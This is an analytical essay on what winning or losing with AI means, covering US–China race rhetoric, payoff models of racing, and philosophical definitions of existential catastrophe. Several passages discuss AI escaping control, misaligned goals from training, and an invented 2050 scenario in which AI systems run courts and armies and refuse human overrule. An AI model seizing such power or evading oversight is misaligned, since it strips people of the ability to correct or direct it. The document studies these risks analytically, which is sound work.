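# What it would mean to win or lose with AI: defining good and bad outcomes

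## Who wins, at what, and by when

People often describe the long-run effects of artificial intelligence as the result of a contest. Politicians want their country to win a race. Some researchers warn that humanity will lose to its own machines, while others hope that AI will go well. Philosophers, lawyers and scholars of international relations have tried to define these phrases, but their definitions conflict, so the same future can count as a victory under one definition and a disaster under another. A government that takes victory to mean an early lead will choose different policies from one that takes it to mean a safe and lasting peace.

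### Three everyday claims

The claim most familiar from American politics is that America must win the AI race. President Donald Trump made it in a television interview in July 2026, predicting that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race" (IANS 2026, *Trump says US must win AI race*). In September he told a White House audience that the race has no second place, only a winner and a loser. *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (MK.ru 2026), a Russian report of the event, remarked that he had named no deadline or conditions for the contest. In this race, countries compete for a lead over other countries, which is also the official aim of the administration's AI plan.

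The claim that "humanity will lose to AI" puts all people, Americans and Chinese alike, on one side and a machine on the other. The stake is survival, or at least the power to decide what happens on Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who has warned about advanced AI for two decades, wrote in TIME in 2023 that the likely result of humanity "facing down an opposed superhuman intelligence is a total loss". In a later book, he and Nate Soares compared the fight to a cavalry regiment of 1825 meeting a modern army. A writer in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, introduced that comparison by asking who would win if such a machine fought all 8.3 billion people now alive.

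The third claim, that AI will go well, involves no opponent, and it means little until someone describes the good result. The philosopher William MacAskill made this complaint in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. He said that many companies now want to build AI as capable as humans, but nobody has a picture of the good society that would follow, with people and trillions of AI beings living side by side. He included himself, saying "I have no clue what that good society looks like." Under this claim, AI has to go well for everyone with a stake in the future, which in MacAskill's account may include the AI systems.

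A single event could bear on all three claims. If an American company built a machine that then escaped everyone's control, America would have won the race to build it, but humanity would have lost to it.

### AGI, superintelligence and alignment

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than that. Both definitions come from *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), which suggests that a superintelligence might be "as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice". Neither definition requires consciousness. As the paper points out, a system can pursue a complicated strategy whether or not it is conscious.

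The line between AGI and earlier AI is blurred, which makes AGI hard to use as a finish line. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the combined estimate gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people on nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues note that estimates of AGI's arrival have since moved much closer, and that a few writers hold that it has already arrived. If those writers are right, somebody has already won the race to AGI. Axios describes a similar problem in *AI's global race in the dark*: no two companies or experts share a definition of "smart", so nobody can say with confidence which of two leading models is smarter.

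"Superintelligence" has recently acquired a second, official meaning. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs American agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". As MeriTalk reported in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new name covers the same technologies that existing law counts as AI, however modest. A week earlier, two progressive members of Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, had proposed to ban "superintelligence". They meant one type of AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In the official sense, a ban on superintelligence would cover all AI. Researchers use the word only in the narrower sense.

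An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its designers mean to give it, and the alignment problem is the worry that it will pursue others. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. The designers may state the objective badly, and the system may follow what they wrote even if it recognises what they wanted. Training may also give the system the wrong goal. Reinforcement learning, a central training method, rewards a system for what it does, but many different goals can lead to the same behaviour. The designers may therefore not learn which goal the system has until it meets a situation unlike those it trained in.

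Alignment in this sense does not guarantee a good outcome. The definition refers to the designers' goals, and states and leaders will probably demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's, as Rendall and colleagues expect. An AI system that faithfully served a dictator would be aligned from his point of view but might be a calamity for everyone else.

### The five parts of an outcome specification

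Comparing claims about winning and losing requires filling in what they leave out. An outcome specification is a statement of who wins or loses (the party), by what standard, past what threshold, compared with what, and judged at what date. Trump's version of the first claim includes the party, the United States, and the comparison, which is with China and everybody else. It lacks a date and a standard, since a country can be number one at many things. It is also unclear whether a lead of any size would be enough. These gaps matter because changing any one of the five parts alone can turn a win into a loss.

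The space race is the standard historical comparison, and Axios calls it inconclusive. The Soviet Union put the first human into space and the United States put the first humans on the Moon, so the winner depends on the standard. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) accept that the space race had a clear finish, a "flag-on-the-Moon moment", but argue that AI has none. The Moon was a clear finish only because President Kennedy chose it as the goal in May 1961, weeks after Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth. A country that has lost by one standard can often find another by which it may still win. There are many to choose from in AI. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* lists at least five races between the United States and China, including those to innovate, to bring AI into the economy and to shape the technology that the rest of the world uses. By its analysis,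 the United States may have a narrow lead in the first but is much less secure in the other four.

Even if everyone agreed to judge the race by the capability of the best model, they would still have to decide when a lead counts as a win. After Trump vowed in July 2025 to win the race, Axios reported that most experts put the American lead at a couple of years at most, and perhaps only months. If any lead counts, America was winning. Arbel and Tokson argue that a lead brings no lasting victory unless the leader uses it to disable the rival permanently, whether by conquest, by destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or by a threat of annihilation credible enough to force permanent submission. By that test, nobody was close to winning, and it is doubtful that most people who call for victory would want it on those terms.

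Whether a country has won depends on the date of judgment as much as on the threshold. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the American essayist Gwern Branwen asks advocates of racing what their country would do if it reached AGI a year or two before China. It would have won on the day of the breakthrough, but China would then know that AGI is possible, could copy or steal much of the method, and would have every reason to hurry. Branwen considers several ways the leader might use its time, including sabotaging Chinese programmes by hacking, launching air strikes, sharing the technology, and simply enjoying rapid growth until China's systems arrive. He doubts that any government has chosen among these. If the leader has not, both countries may have AGI a year later, with no winner.

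Two terms help describe what a single date leaves out. An end state is a lasting condition of the world that a process settles into. Arbel and Tokson deny that competition over AI has a clear end state. A trajectory is the whole course of the future, including what remains possible at each point. Two worlds might look identical on the first day of 2050 even though people could still change their institutions in only one of them. The worlds are on different trajectories, but someone who judged them only by how they looked that day would rate them equally.

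Whether a country has won depends on what its position is compared with, as the atomic bomb shows. The United States built the bomb because it feared that Germany would build one first, and it won outright against Germany, which, Axios recalls, had surrendered before the Americans revealed or used the weapon. Branwen grants that the United States ended the war in a good position, but argues that it could have ended in an even better one if it had not started a nuclear contest that it had no plan for finishing. He is comparing the outcome with the best position the United States could have reached, not with a rival's position. Similarly, suppose AI raises one country's income by half and doubles its rival's, when a treaty between them would have tripled both. The first country has won compared with its own past, but lost compared with its rival or with what the treaty would have brought.

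That leaves the question of who wins. Branwen asks advocates of a race who the "you" is that will carry out their plan once the race is over. This matters because the engineers who build a system, the company that owns it and the government that commandeers it may want different things. Rendall and colleagues call the race to superintelligence "a race that all humanity could lose". They argue that at most one party can win, and that nothing guarantees the winner will be the United States, or even human. A state with a decisive advantage could end the present order, in which no authority stands above states, and put itself at the top. A superintelligence that escaped control could take that position instead.

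### Zero-sum and positive-sum games

People who talk about winning make an assumption about how the contest is structured. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so the two players' payoffs add up to zero however the game ends. In a positive-sum game, the total depends on what the players do, and some outcomes leave both better off, as trade normally does. The total can also shrink, so both may lose.

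The entry *AI race* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines an AI race as a competition between rival teams to be the first to develop advanced AI. It describes the race's structure as "winner-take-all", meaning that the first team gets all or most of the benefits. Such a race is not necessarily a zero-sum game, because the teams' conduct may also affect the size of the benefits.

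Suppose two countries can each hurry or take care. If both take care, each gets a benefit of 50. If both hurry, there is a 30% chance of an accident in which each loses 100, and a 70% chance that one of them, with equal odds, gets 100 and the other gets nothing. Each country can then expect 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 5. Hurrying therefore reduces their joint expected benefit from 100 to 10, although neither gains an advantage over the other.

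Only one contestant can hold first place, but more than one can gain safety, health and income at the same time. A person who judges the future of AI by rank will therefore see a zero-sum game even where the things people want from AI are positive-sum. Arbel and Tokson object to describing AI development as a race partly for this reason. They say it treats every policy choice as a "zero-sum sprint" and hides options such as shared safety standards. Rank could still matter, though. If the leader could use its position to subjugate the others, as in the lasting victory they describe, coming second would matter a great deal and the contest would be close to zero-sum.

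### An invented test case

The following future is invented. It is a test case and not a forecast.

It is 2050. An American company was the first to build superintelligence. Everyone is alive, and everyone is richer than anyone is today. AI systems run the economy, the courts and the armed forces. They grant most requests, whether for a house, a medical treatment or a new hearing of a lawsuit. When they refuse, no human institution can overrule them, whether it is a parliament, a court, an army or the company that built them.

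A definition of winning or losing with AI should let us judge whether this world won or lost. An American who cared only about being first could cite the company as evidence of a win. Yudkowsky's warning of a total loss doesn't fit well with a population that is alive and rich, but these people hold none of the offices that matter, and they keep their comforts only as long as the systems keep providing them. Whether AI has gone well here depends on the comparison, and today's world is a much easier standard to meet than the best world people could have reached by 2050.

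The description deliberately omits several facts that might decide the matter. It leaves open whether the AI systems seized their position or people handed it to them after a vote, and whether the systems care about human beings or grant requests for some other reason. It also leaves open whether they have experiences of their own, and whether Americans live any better than the rest of the world.

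## Winning a race between countries or companies

In the test case, an American company is the first to build superintelligence. That makes America the winner if winning means being first, but people who talk about an AI race often define winning differently. They may want their country to sell the most AI, use it most widely, have the strongest armed forces, or gain enough power to dominate everyone else. A country could achieve one of these goals and none of the others, and a government that pursues one may have to give up another.

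### Definitions of victory

The simplest standard for winning is reaching AGI first. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues cite the recommendation as a sign that many Americans think the race has begun. What a country gained from being first would depend on what it did next.

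The Trump administration set a broader aim in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race". The plan's opening lines, which Arbel and Tokson quote, describe "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and predict that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. These lines measure American success by the size of the country's AI industry relative to every other country's. They give no date or threshold, so it is unclear whether an ecosystem slightly larger than China's would count as dominance.

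Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, offered a more precise standard in September 2025. "The metric is market share", he said in an interview recounted in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*. He meant the share of the world's AI use that runs on American chips, models and applications. He suggested measuring this by counting the tokens, or fragments of text, that models process, although that would be hard to do for Chinese systems.

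By Krishnan's standard, it can make sense to sell chips to a rival. He argued that exports to China slow the Chinese chipmaker Huawei's progress by taking revenue from it. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had argued earlier that such sales are self-defeating, because even older American chips help Chinese firms improve their models. Chip exports may raise America's share of the chip market this year but lower its share of the model market later.

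People who expect a single breakthrough to decide the race will be much less willing to sell advanced chips abroad. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the idea spread among officials under President Biden that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever reached it first. They concluded that the United States had to slow China by restricting its supply of chips. The Trump administration has at times reasoned the other way. In May 2025, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*, Trump's adviser David Sacks cited the need to win as a reason to sell advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In December, Trump allowed approved Chinese customers to buy Nvidia's second most powerful chip.

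If winning is measured by adoption rather than sales, a country could win with AI that it neither invented nor exported, even if another country had a better model. The Lowy Institute quotes Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, who prefers to speak of winning "the AI future" rather than a race. For him that includes spreading AI through society as well as building good models. He thinks America needs more electric power and a revival of manufacturing, and that China might do better once computing power is no longer the main bottleneck. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, applies a similar standard to the armed forces. Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying that in military AI "speed wins", and that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned systems.

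Others care about the military result, regardless of which country adopts AI faster. Amodei has called on a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). But superiority is a matter of degree, and a country with a much stronger army may still be unable to coerce a rival that has nuclear weapons.

The most demanding standard is a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for technological and other advantages large enough to let their holder "achieve complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) adopt this definition in *Against racing to AGI*. The definition requires only the ability to dominate, so a state could have a decisive strategic advantage and never use it.

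### American and Chinese aims in late 2026

American officials continued to describe the stakes as extreme. *Is America Winning The AI Race?* (Svab, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling an interviewer, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". Most of the ten defence and cybersecurity experts Svab consulted thought the situation might not be quite so apocalyptic. Sacks, who has since left his post, gave a more modest reason for hurrying. He said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

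In November 2026 the Trump administration restricted China's access to chips and negotiated with it in the same week. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against remote access to advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Bessent had pressed for such a step for months while Trump avoided a confrontation with Xi Jinping. Bessent was also due to meet the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, to discuss safety protocols, standards for testing models and a direct line for AI emergencies. Three days after the rule, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "globalist regulation" of AI in any form (*'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). These positions are compatible, because a government can try to beat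 a rival and still share its interest in avoiding an accident.

China's best-known official target comes from a 2017 State Council plan, which aimed to make the country a world-leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Unlike the American definitions, the target has a date, but "world-leading" could mean many things. Chinese commentators in late 2026 put more weight on use than on having the best model. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Xiang Ligang, a telecoms expert. He conceded that the gap between the top Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time", but said China could match or beat the United States at making practical models cheap and widely available. Xiang is an analyst, not an official, and the standard he prefers is the one China is more likely to meet.

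It is therefore doubtful that both governments are trying to win the same race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment supports the view that China is racing to AGI. More than a year later, Rendall and colleagues thought China did not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence. If China wants affordable AI throughout its economy and America wants the best model, each could reach its goal by 2030 and declare victory.

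### Winning as a company

The historian Niall Ferguson describes two AI races in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), one between two superpowers and another among a handful of companies. For a company, winning usually means profit, and investors seem to expect a lot of it. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, said in an interview in Homeland Security News Wire's *Who’ll Win AI Race?* that AI companies' valuations and spending fit a "winner-take-most" market, like Google's in search or Meta's in social networking.

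Furman suspects that AI may turn out more like the car industry. If a car's top speed rises from 300 to 500 miles an hour, racing drivers will care, but 100 is enough for everyone else. He thinks the best models will matter for cybersecurity and some advanced research, while most customers will increasingly manage with far worse ones. The company with the best model would then win a shrinking part of the market.

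Companies can also win by one commercial standard while losing by another. Most leading Chinese AI companies let anyone download their best models for free, which has made the models popular even in the United States. But China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. By Krishnan's standard, every American who uses a Chinese model counts against the United States, even if the Chinese company earns nothing from it.

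A company's success may not help its country. When Nvidia sells a chip to a Chinese laboratory, its shareholders gain, but the United States may lose some of its lead. A government can also weaken its country's companies. Axios notes that the administration demanded a cut of Nvidia's sales to China, which left the company with less money to build faster.

### Does the race have a finish line?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum direct their argument against a view they call AGI Racing, which holds that a powerful state serves its own interests by accelerating AI in order to reach AGI before its rivals. They reconstruct four assumptions behind it:

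1. AGI is technically feasible soon.
2. A state that controls AGI while its competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other actor is already racing to AGI, or is likely to.

The assumption that AGI would confer a decisive strategic advantage matters most, because the authors define a race as a competition with a clear goal state, a condition that ends it once someone reaches it. Countries compete to have larger economies, but there is no "GDP race", since no level of national income ends the competition. A decisive strategic advantage would end a competition over AI, and the authors find it unclear what else could. If AGI does not confer one, what people call the AI race is a continuing competition in which a country that falls behind can catch up.

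A government can choose a finish line, as Kennedy did with the Moon. The White House could announce that America wins if its AI stack handles two-thirds of the world's tokens in 2030. That would be a race in the ordinary sense, but the paper also points out that losing it would be much less frightening. Without a decisive strategic advantage, the winner could not dominate all the other nations, at least if they acted together. Choosing a finish line therefore doesn't make second place dangerous enough to justify running serious risks to avoid it.

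The paper then questions whether AGI would confer such an advantage. Advocates of racing seem to expect that, at some level of AI capability, a state will gain a decisive advantage over any rival even one level below. But progress may be more continuous, so that no single step is decisive. A state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* likewise argues that the advantage depends on the gap in capabilities, and that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically lead to American supremacy.

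Keeping a large lead could be difficult. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research suggesting that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. A follower can also train its model on the outputs of the leader's model (distillation) or steal the leader's model. Experts generally put AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level scale of cybersecurity, where level five means defence against the best-resourced states. If those methods failed, a desperate rival could sabotage or bomb data centres. Even a large lead in software might not quickly produce enough drones and other weapons, because progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

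The best reply is that the gap could widen suddenly. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would improve AI research, which would produce better AI systems, and so on. A lead of a few months could then be worth several generations of capability. The paper accepts this possibility for the sake of argument, but responds that such rapid progress also makes the leading state more likely to lose control of its systems, and a state that does not control its AI has no decisive advantage. The paper concedes that none of these considerations is conclusive. The outcome depends on how fast AI improves itself and whether people can control it at that speed, and there is little direct evidence about either.

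### The payoff tables

Even a small chance of a decisive advantage might justify racing if the alternative were to let a rival have it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model this as a game in which two countries each choose to race or hold back. On the view of those who favour racing, a country gets a payoff of 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races.

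With these numbers, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Racing brings 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. They call this game a prisoner's dilemma because two countries that follow their own interests end up with 2 each, when both could have had 3 by holding back. The paper then revises the payoffs in three steps, each keeping the earlier changes.

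| Version of the game | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Adding catastrophic risks | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Adding doubts about a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Adding catastrophic risks lowers the value of a race to 1 for both countries, but racing is still the best choice because holding back while the rival races is worth 0. Doubts about the decisive advantage then reduce the value of racing alone to 3, so racing and holding back are equally good if the rival holds back. A purely selfish country would still have no reason to hold back, since racing is never worse. The choice changes only when the value of mutual restraint rises to 5. A country then does best to hold back if its rival does, and to race if its rival races. This is called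 a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but are tempted to go after a hare alone.

The final numbers can be used to estimate roughly how much trust is needed. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 5*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Holding back is better if *p* is greater than one-third. This is only an illustration, because the numbers are meant to rank the outcomes, not to measure the differences between them.

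Their allowance for catastrophe may also be too small. In a footnote, they admit that human extinction could be substantially worse than a rival's gaining a decisive advantage, yet their table gives a mutual race the higher payoff. Suppose instead that a catastrophe is worth −10 to both countries, including one that held back, and that its probability is 10% if one country races and 20% if both do. Applied to the original payoffs, these invented figures give the following averages for one country:

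| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | −1 |
| Race | 2.6 | −0.4 |

Racing alone, for example, is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6. The risk of catastrophe turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma even without any added benefit from cooperation. If the probability of catastrophe in a mutual race rises from 20% to 30%, racing against a racing rival is worth −1.6, and holding back is the best choice whatever the rival does.

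When a rival is already racing, the important question is how much danger a country adds by joining in. Advocates of racing can argue that joining adds little, because the rival's programme creates most of the risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no rival is certain to race, and that a country that races gives others a reason to follow. They take no position on what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race no matter what. They also think that deterrence or an enforceable agreement could change a rival's choice, although they worry that threats to destroy data centres could lead to war.

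### From a better model to an actual gain

The payoff tables assign a value to winning but don't show how a country could win. Andrew Lohn examines that step in *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a policy research organisation at Georgetown University. He argues that developing and deploying AI should not be goals in themselves. AI must first give its owner a specific competitive advantage. The owner then needs a theory of victory, an account of how that advantage leads to success despite an adversary's efforts to prevent it.

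Superior AI can fail to get a country what it wants at several stages. Suppose a country has the best model for finding flaws in software and gives it to its military hackers. They gain no advantage if the enemy has already fixed the flaws. If they do break into the enemy's networks, they still need a way to turn the intrusion into something their country wants, such as a concession in a dispute.

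AI has too many uses for Lohn to assess each one, so he considers eight types of competitive advantage. Using examples from game theory, athletics, chess, cybersecurity and finance, he shows how an AI advantage of each type could be decisive, substantial, negligible or even counterproductive. He expects only a few advantages to be decisive, because other bottlenecks will limit what AI can do, adversaries will take countermeasures, and the lead in AI may be too small and brief.

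Lohn then describes six theories of victory. One is cooperation, in which partners share the supply chain and the rewards. Another is dominance, in which a stronger competitor enforces its will on a weaker one that has little recourse. He judges that dominance has been the main American approach to AI, both among companies and in foreign policy. A third is denial, or preventing an adversary from achieving its goals, for instance with export controls. Denial can succeed even if the country using it gains nothing else. In November 2026 the American government combined these three theories. It used a chip rule for denial, sought cooperation through talks and declared dominance as its goal.

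### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage, comparable perhaps only to nuclear weapons, and wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". On his premises, some state will gain this power, and if a democracy holds back, another state will gain it instead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the fear behind the argument, which is that an authoritarian state would use its advantage to abolish free elections, spread human-rights abuses and control populations permanently. If that is the likely alternative to racing, a considerable risk of accident may be worth taking.

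The argument can also appeal to everyone's interests, not only the winner's. A liberal democracy with a decisive advantage might leave other states largely alone, or it might spread liberal democracy. Amodei hopes that a lead in AI could bring about an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without an equal. For this argument to work, democracies only have to be less likely than dictatorships to abuse such power, which is plausible as long as the power remains under democratic control.

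Advocates add that racing could bring the benefits of AI sooner, including cures for diseases and faster economic growth. It might also help with safety, because researchers learn most about advanced systems by studying them and can use them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond with a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe if its systems are less capable than the most capable system it could handle safely. When tests show that the next system would cross that limit, the developer has to stop, and a race makes stopping harder. If development goes twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to use each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

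The economics blogger Noah Smith argues in *America is still beating China in the AI race* (Noahpinion, September 2026) that a lead in AI matters even if it doesn't bring world domination. If China's AI could break into American bank accounts and erase people's savings, the United States would hardly launch nuclear weapons in return. It also couldn't retaliate by hacking if China's better AI defended Chinese networks. Smith recognises that AI might instead help defenders, by finding and fixing flaws before anyone attacks. But if it helps attackers more, a large and lasting lead could be dangerous well before it became decisive.

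Smith also believes China would be more likely to cooperate on safety if America were comfortably ahead. That is possible, but a country far behind may just as well suspect that an agreement is meant to keep it behind. Svab's sources say Beijing already suspects that American safety initiatives are ways to assess Chinese capabilities and weaknesses. Others, such as Dodge and Hochberg (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject such agreements altogether.

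### Replies to the case for racing

Katzke and Futerman accept Aschenbrenner's central premise and try to show that it counts against racing. For superintelligence to give its first developer a decisive military advantage, they argue, military power would have to improve extremely rapidly, or other states could keep pace. Superintelligence would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, or a rival could still threaten to destroy American cities. Rendall and colleagues, however, cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence.

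If both conditions hold, a state faces three obstacles to victory:

- **War.** A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the project before it is complete. The racing state could avoid this danger if its rival did not understand the stakes, but then the rival would have no reason to race. Secrecy would also work, but the project is probably too large to hide. A rival might hold its fire if it thought it could win, but then victory would be far from certain.
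- **Loss of control.** A machine able to defeat the armed forces of a superpower could also defeat those of the state that built it. The rapid progress that would make the advantage decisive would also make control hardest.
- **Concentrated power.** Whoever commanded such a system would have unprecedented power at home as well as abroad, which might end the democracy that the project was supposed to protect.

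Katzke and Futerman conclude that states which understand all this are in a trust dilemma. These states would prefer mutual restraint and will race only if they expect others to, so a way to verify restraint could prevent the race.

The argument is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner because it uses his own assumption. It is much weaker against Smith or Krishnan, who could give up the idea of a decisive military advantage and still want America to lead. Katzke and Futerman do not object to that, since they say a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. The threat to democracy matters most for the claim that a democratic winner would be better for the world, because the winner may not stay democratic after its victory.

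Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, co-wrote *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, which lists at least five races. In his January 2026 Foreign Affairs article, *The Myth of the AI Race*, he counts computing infrastructure and the use of AI in machines such as robots and weapons among the separate domains of competition. American firms control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10%, but their best models already differ only marginally on many practical tasks. He thinks the most likely result is an "asymmetric" division of power, in which America leads in the most advanced AI services while China spreads cheaper technology abroad and puts AI into factories.

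Kahl's forecast assumes that an advantage in one domain does not easily carry over to the others. An advocate of racing could answer that AGI would change this, because a system that can do any cognitive work could also design better robots and chips and plan cheaper factories. A big enough lead in models might then become a lead in every domain. Kahl and Aschenbrenner disagree mainly about how quickly software can overcome physical limits, which no one can determine from today's market shares.

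Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Branwen recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann's plan to bomb Moscow at once might have preserved nuclear supremacy, but that the United States was never going to do it. An advantage that is decisive in theory may thus be of little use to a state unwilling to exploit it. Branwen also rejects the suggestion that the winner could ask its AGIs for a plan. Better advice will not help if the leaders have already refused to carry out the only plans that would work.

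### The test case

In the world of 2050, the United States has won if victory means building superintelligence first. It has probably also won if victory means market share, because the American share could be close to 100% if the systems that run the economy descend from the company's invention. But Krishnan wanted market share for economic dominance and national security, and Americans in 2050 can no longer direct the systems that would provide either.

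AI runs the economy, the courts and the armed forces, so adoption is complete, but it is less clear who has won by this standard. If the rest of the world lives as Americans do, every country has adopted AI to the same extent and the race is a draw. If other countries are much poorer, the United States has won on adoption, although no American decided how the AI systems would use their power.

No country wins by the standard of military superiority, because no president or general can overrule the AI systems that run the armed forces, even though those forces may be stronger than any in history. No country has a decisive strategic advantage either, if only human institutions can hold one. But Bostrom's definition does not require a human holder, so if the AI systems can impose their will on everyone, they won the race. Katzke and Futerman's obstacles would explain this result if the United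 States avoided war but lost control of the systems it built. They would not explain it if voters willingly handed power to the systems, and whether anyone lost would then depend on why the voters did so.

The company won the race by an investor's standards. It beat its competitors to the most valuable product ever made, and its shareholders are presumably rich. But everyone else is rich too, and the company's owners have no more recourse than anyone else when the AI systems it built refuse its requests.

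## Losing as existential catastrophe

People who warn that humanity could lose to AI mean a loss that could never be repaired, unlike a race between companies or countries, where someone else wins and the loser can often try again. Philosophers call this kind of irreparable loss an existential catastrophe, which is roughly an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. They disagree about which events qualify, and even about whether anyone has to die.

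### Bostrom's definitions

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one that, if realised, would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". To qualify, a disaster has to affect all of humankind and leave no way to recover. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible, but Bostrom classed it as endurable because humanity could eventually recover.

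*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) reworded the definition of an existential risk as one that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and ...". The word "premature" matters because physical laws make the end of all life inevitable. Bostrom counts humanity's end as a success if it has realised a reasonably large part of its potential by then.

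Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes by their relation to technological maturity, a state in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. Humanity may die out before reaching maturity, or survive but never reach it (permanent stagnation). It may reach maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", permanently realising only a small part of the value it could have had. Or it may reach maturity in a good state and later ruin its prospects. Deciding whether a future is flawed or ruined requires a value judgement, while extinction and stagnation are matters of fact. Bostrom counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even one that some theory of value would rate as fairly benign.

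Bostrom uses a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why extinction differs from other disasters. Parfit imagined peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the greatest difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors of the first could continue a history that has barely begun. Bostrom calculates that at least 10 quadrillion people could still live if the Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years. He puts outcomes in which survivors could never rebuild, or never escape a tyrant, in the same category as extinction because they might also lose most of that future.

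### What "potential" means

The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". For Ord, this means getting locked into a bad set of futures, in which there might be no people, people but no civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers this essentially equivalent to Bostrom's definition, since a species that dies out also loses its potential.

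Ord deliberately left open how the possible futures determine our potential. Carlsmith (2021) discusses the resulting difficulty in a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, and one of Greaves's examples illustrates it. In it, a dictatorship takes over the world, and its technology makes it very likely to last until humanity dies out, with about a 1% chance that someone will overthrow it.

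If potential means what could happen, humanity's potential is the value of the best future still open to it. The dictatorship then destroys no potential, because its victims could still overthrow it and reach that future. Carlsmith points out that a wonderful future is always open to a totalitarian regime or an AI system in the sense that the rulers could choose it if they wanted, just as he could jump out of a window but won't.

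Potential might instead mean how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible policy. But under a dictatorship, the best policy is presumably for the dictator to step down, so humanity's potential would seem intact. Greaves rejects this reading because many existential catastrophes are catastrophes precisely because nobody expects humanity to follow the best policy. One could consider only the best policy for people outside the regime, but potential would then depend on how likely they were to succeed.

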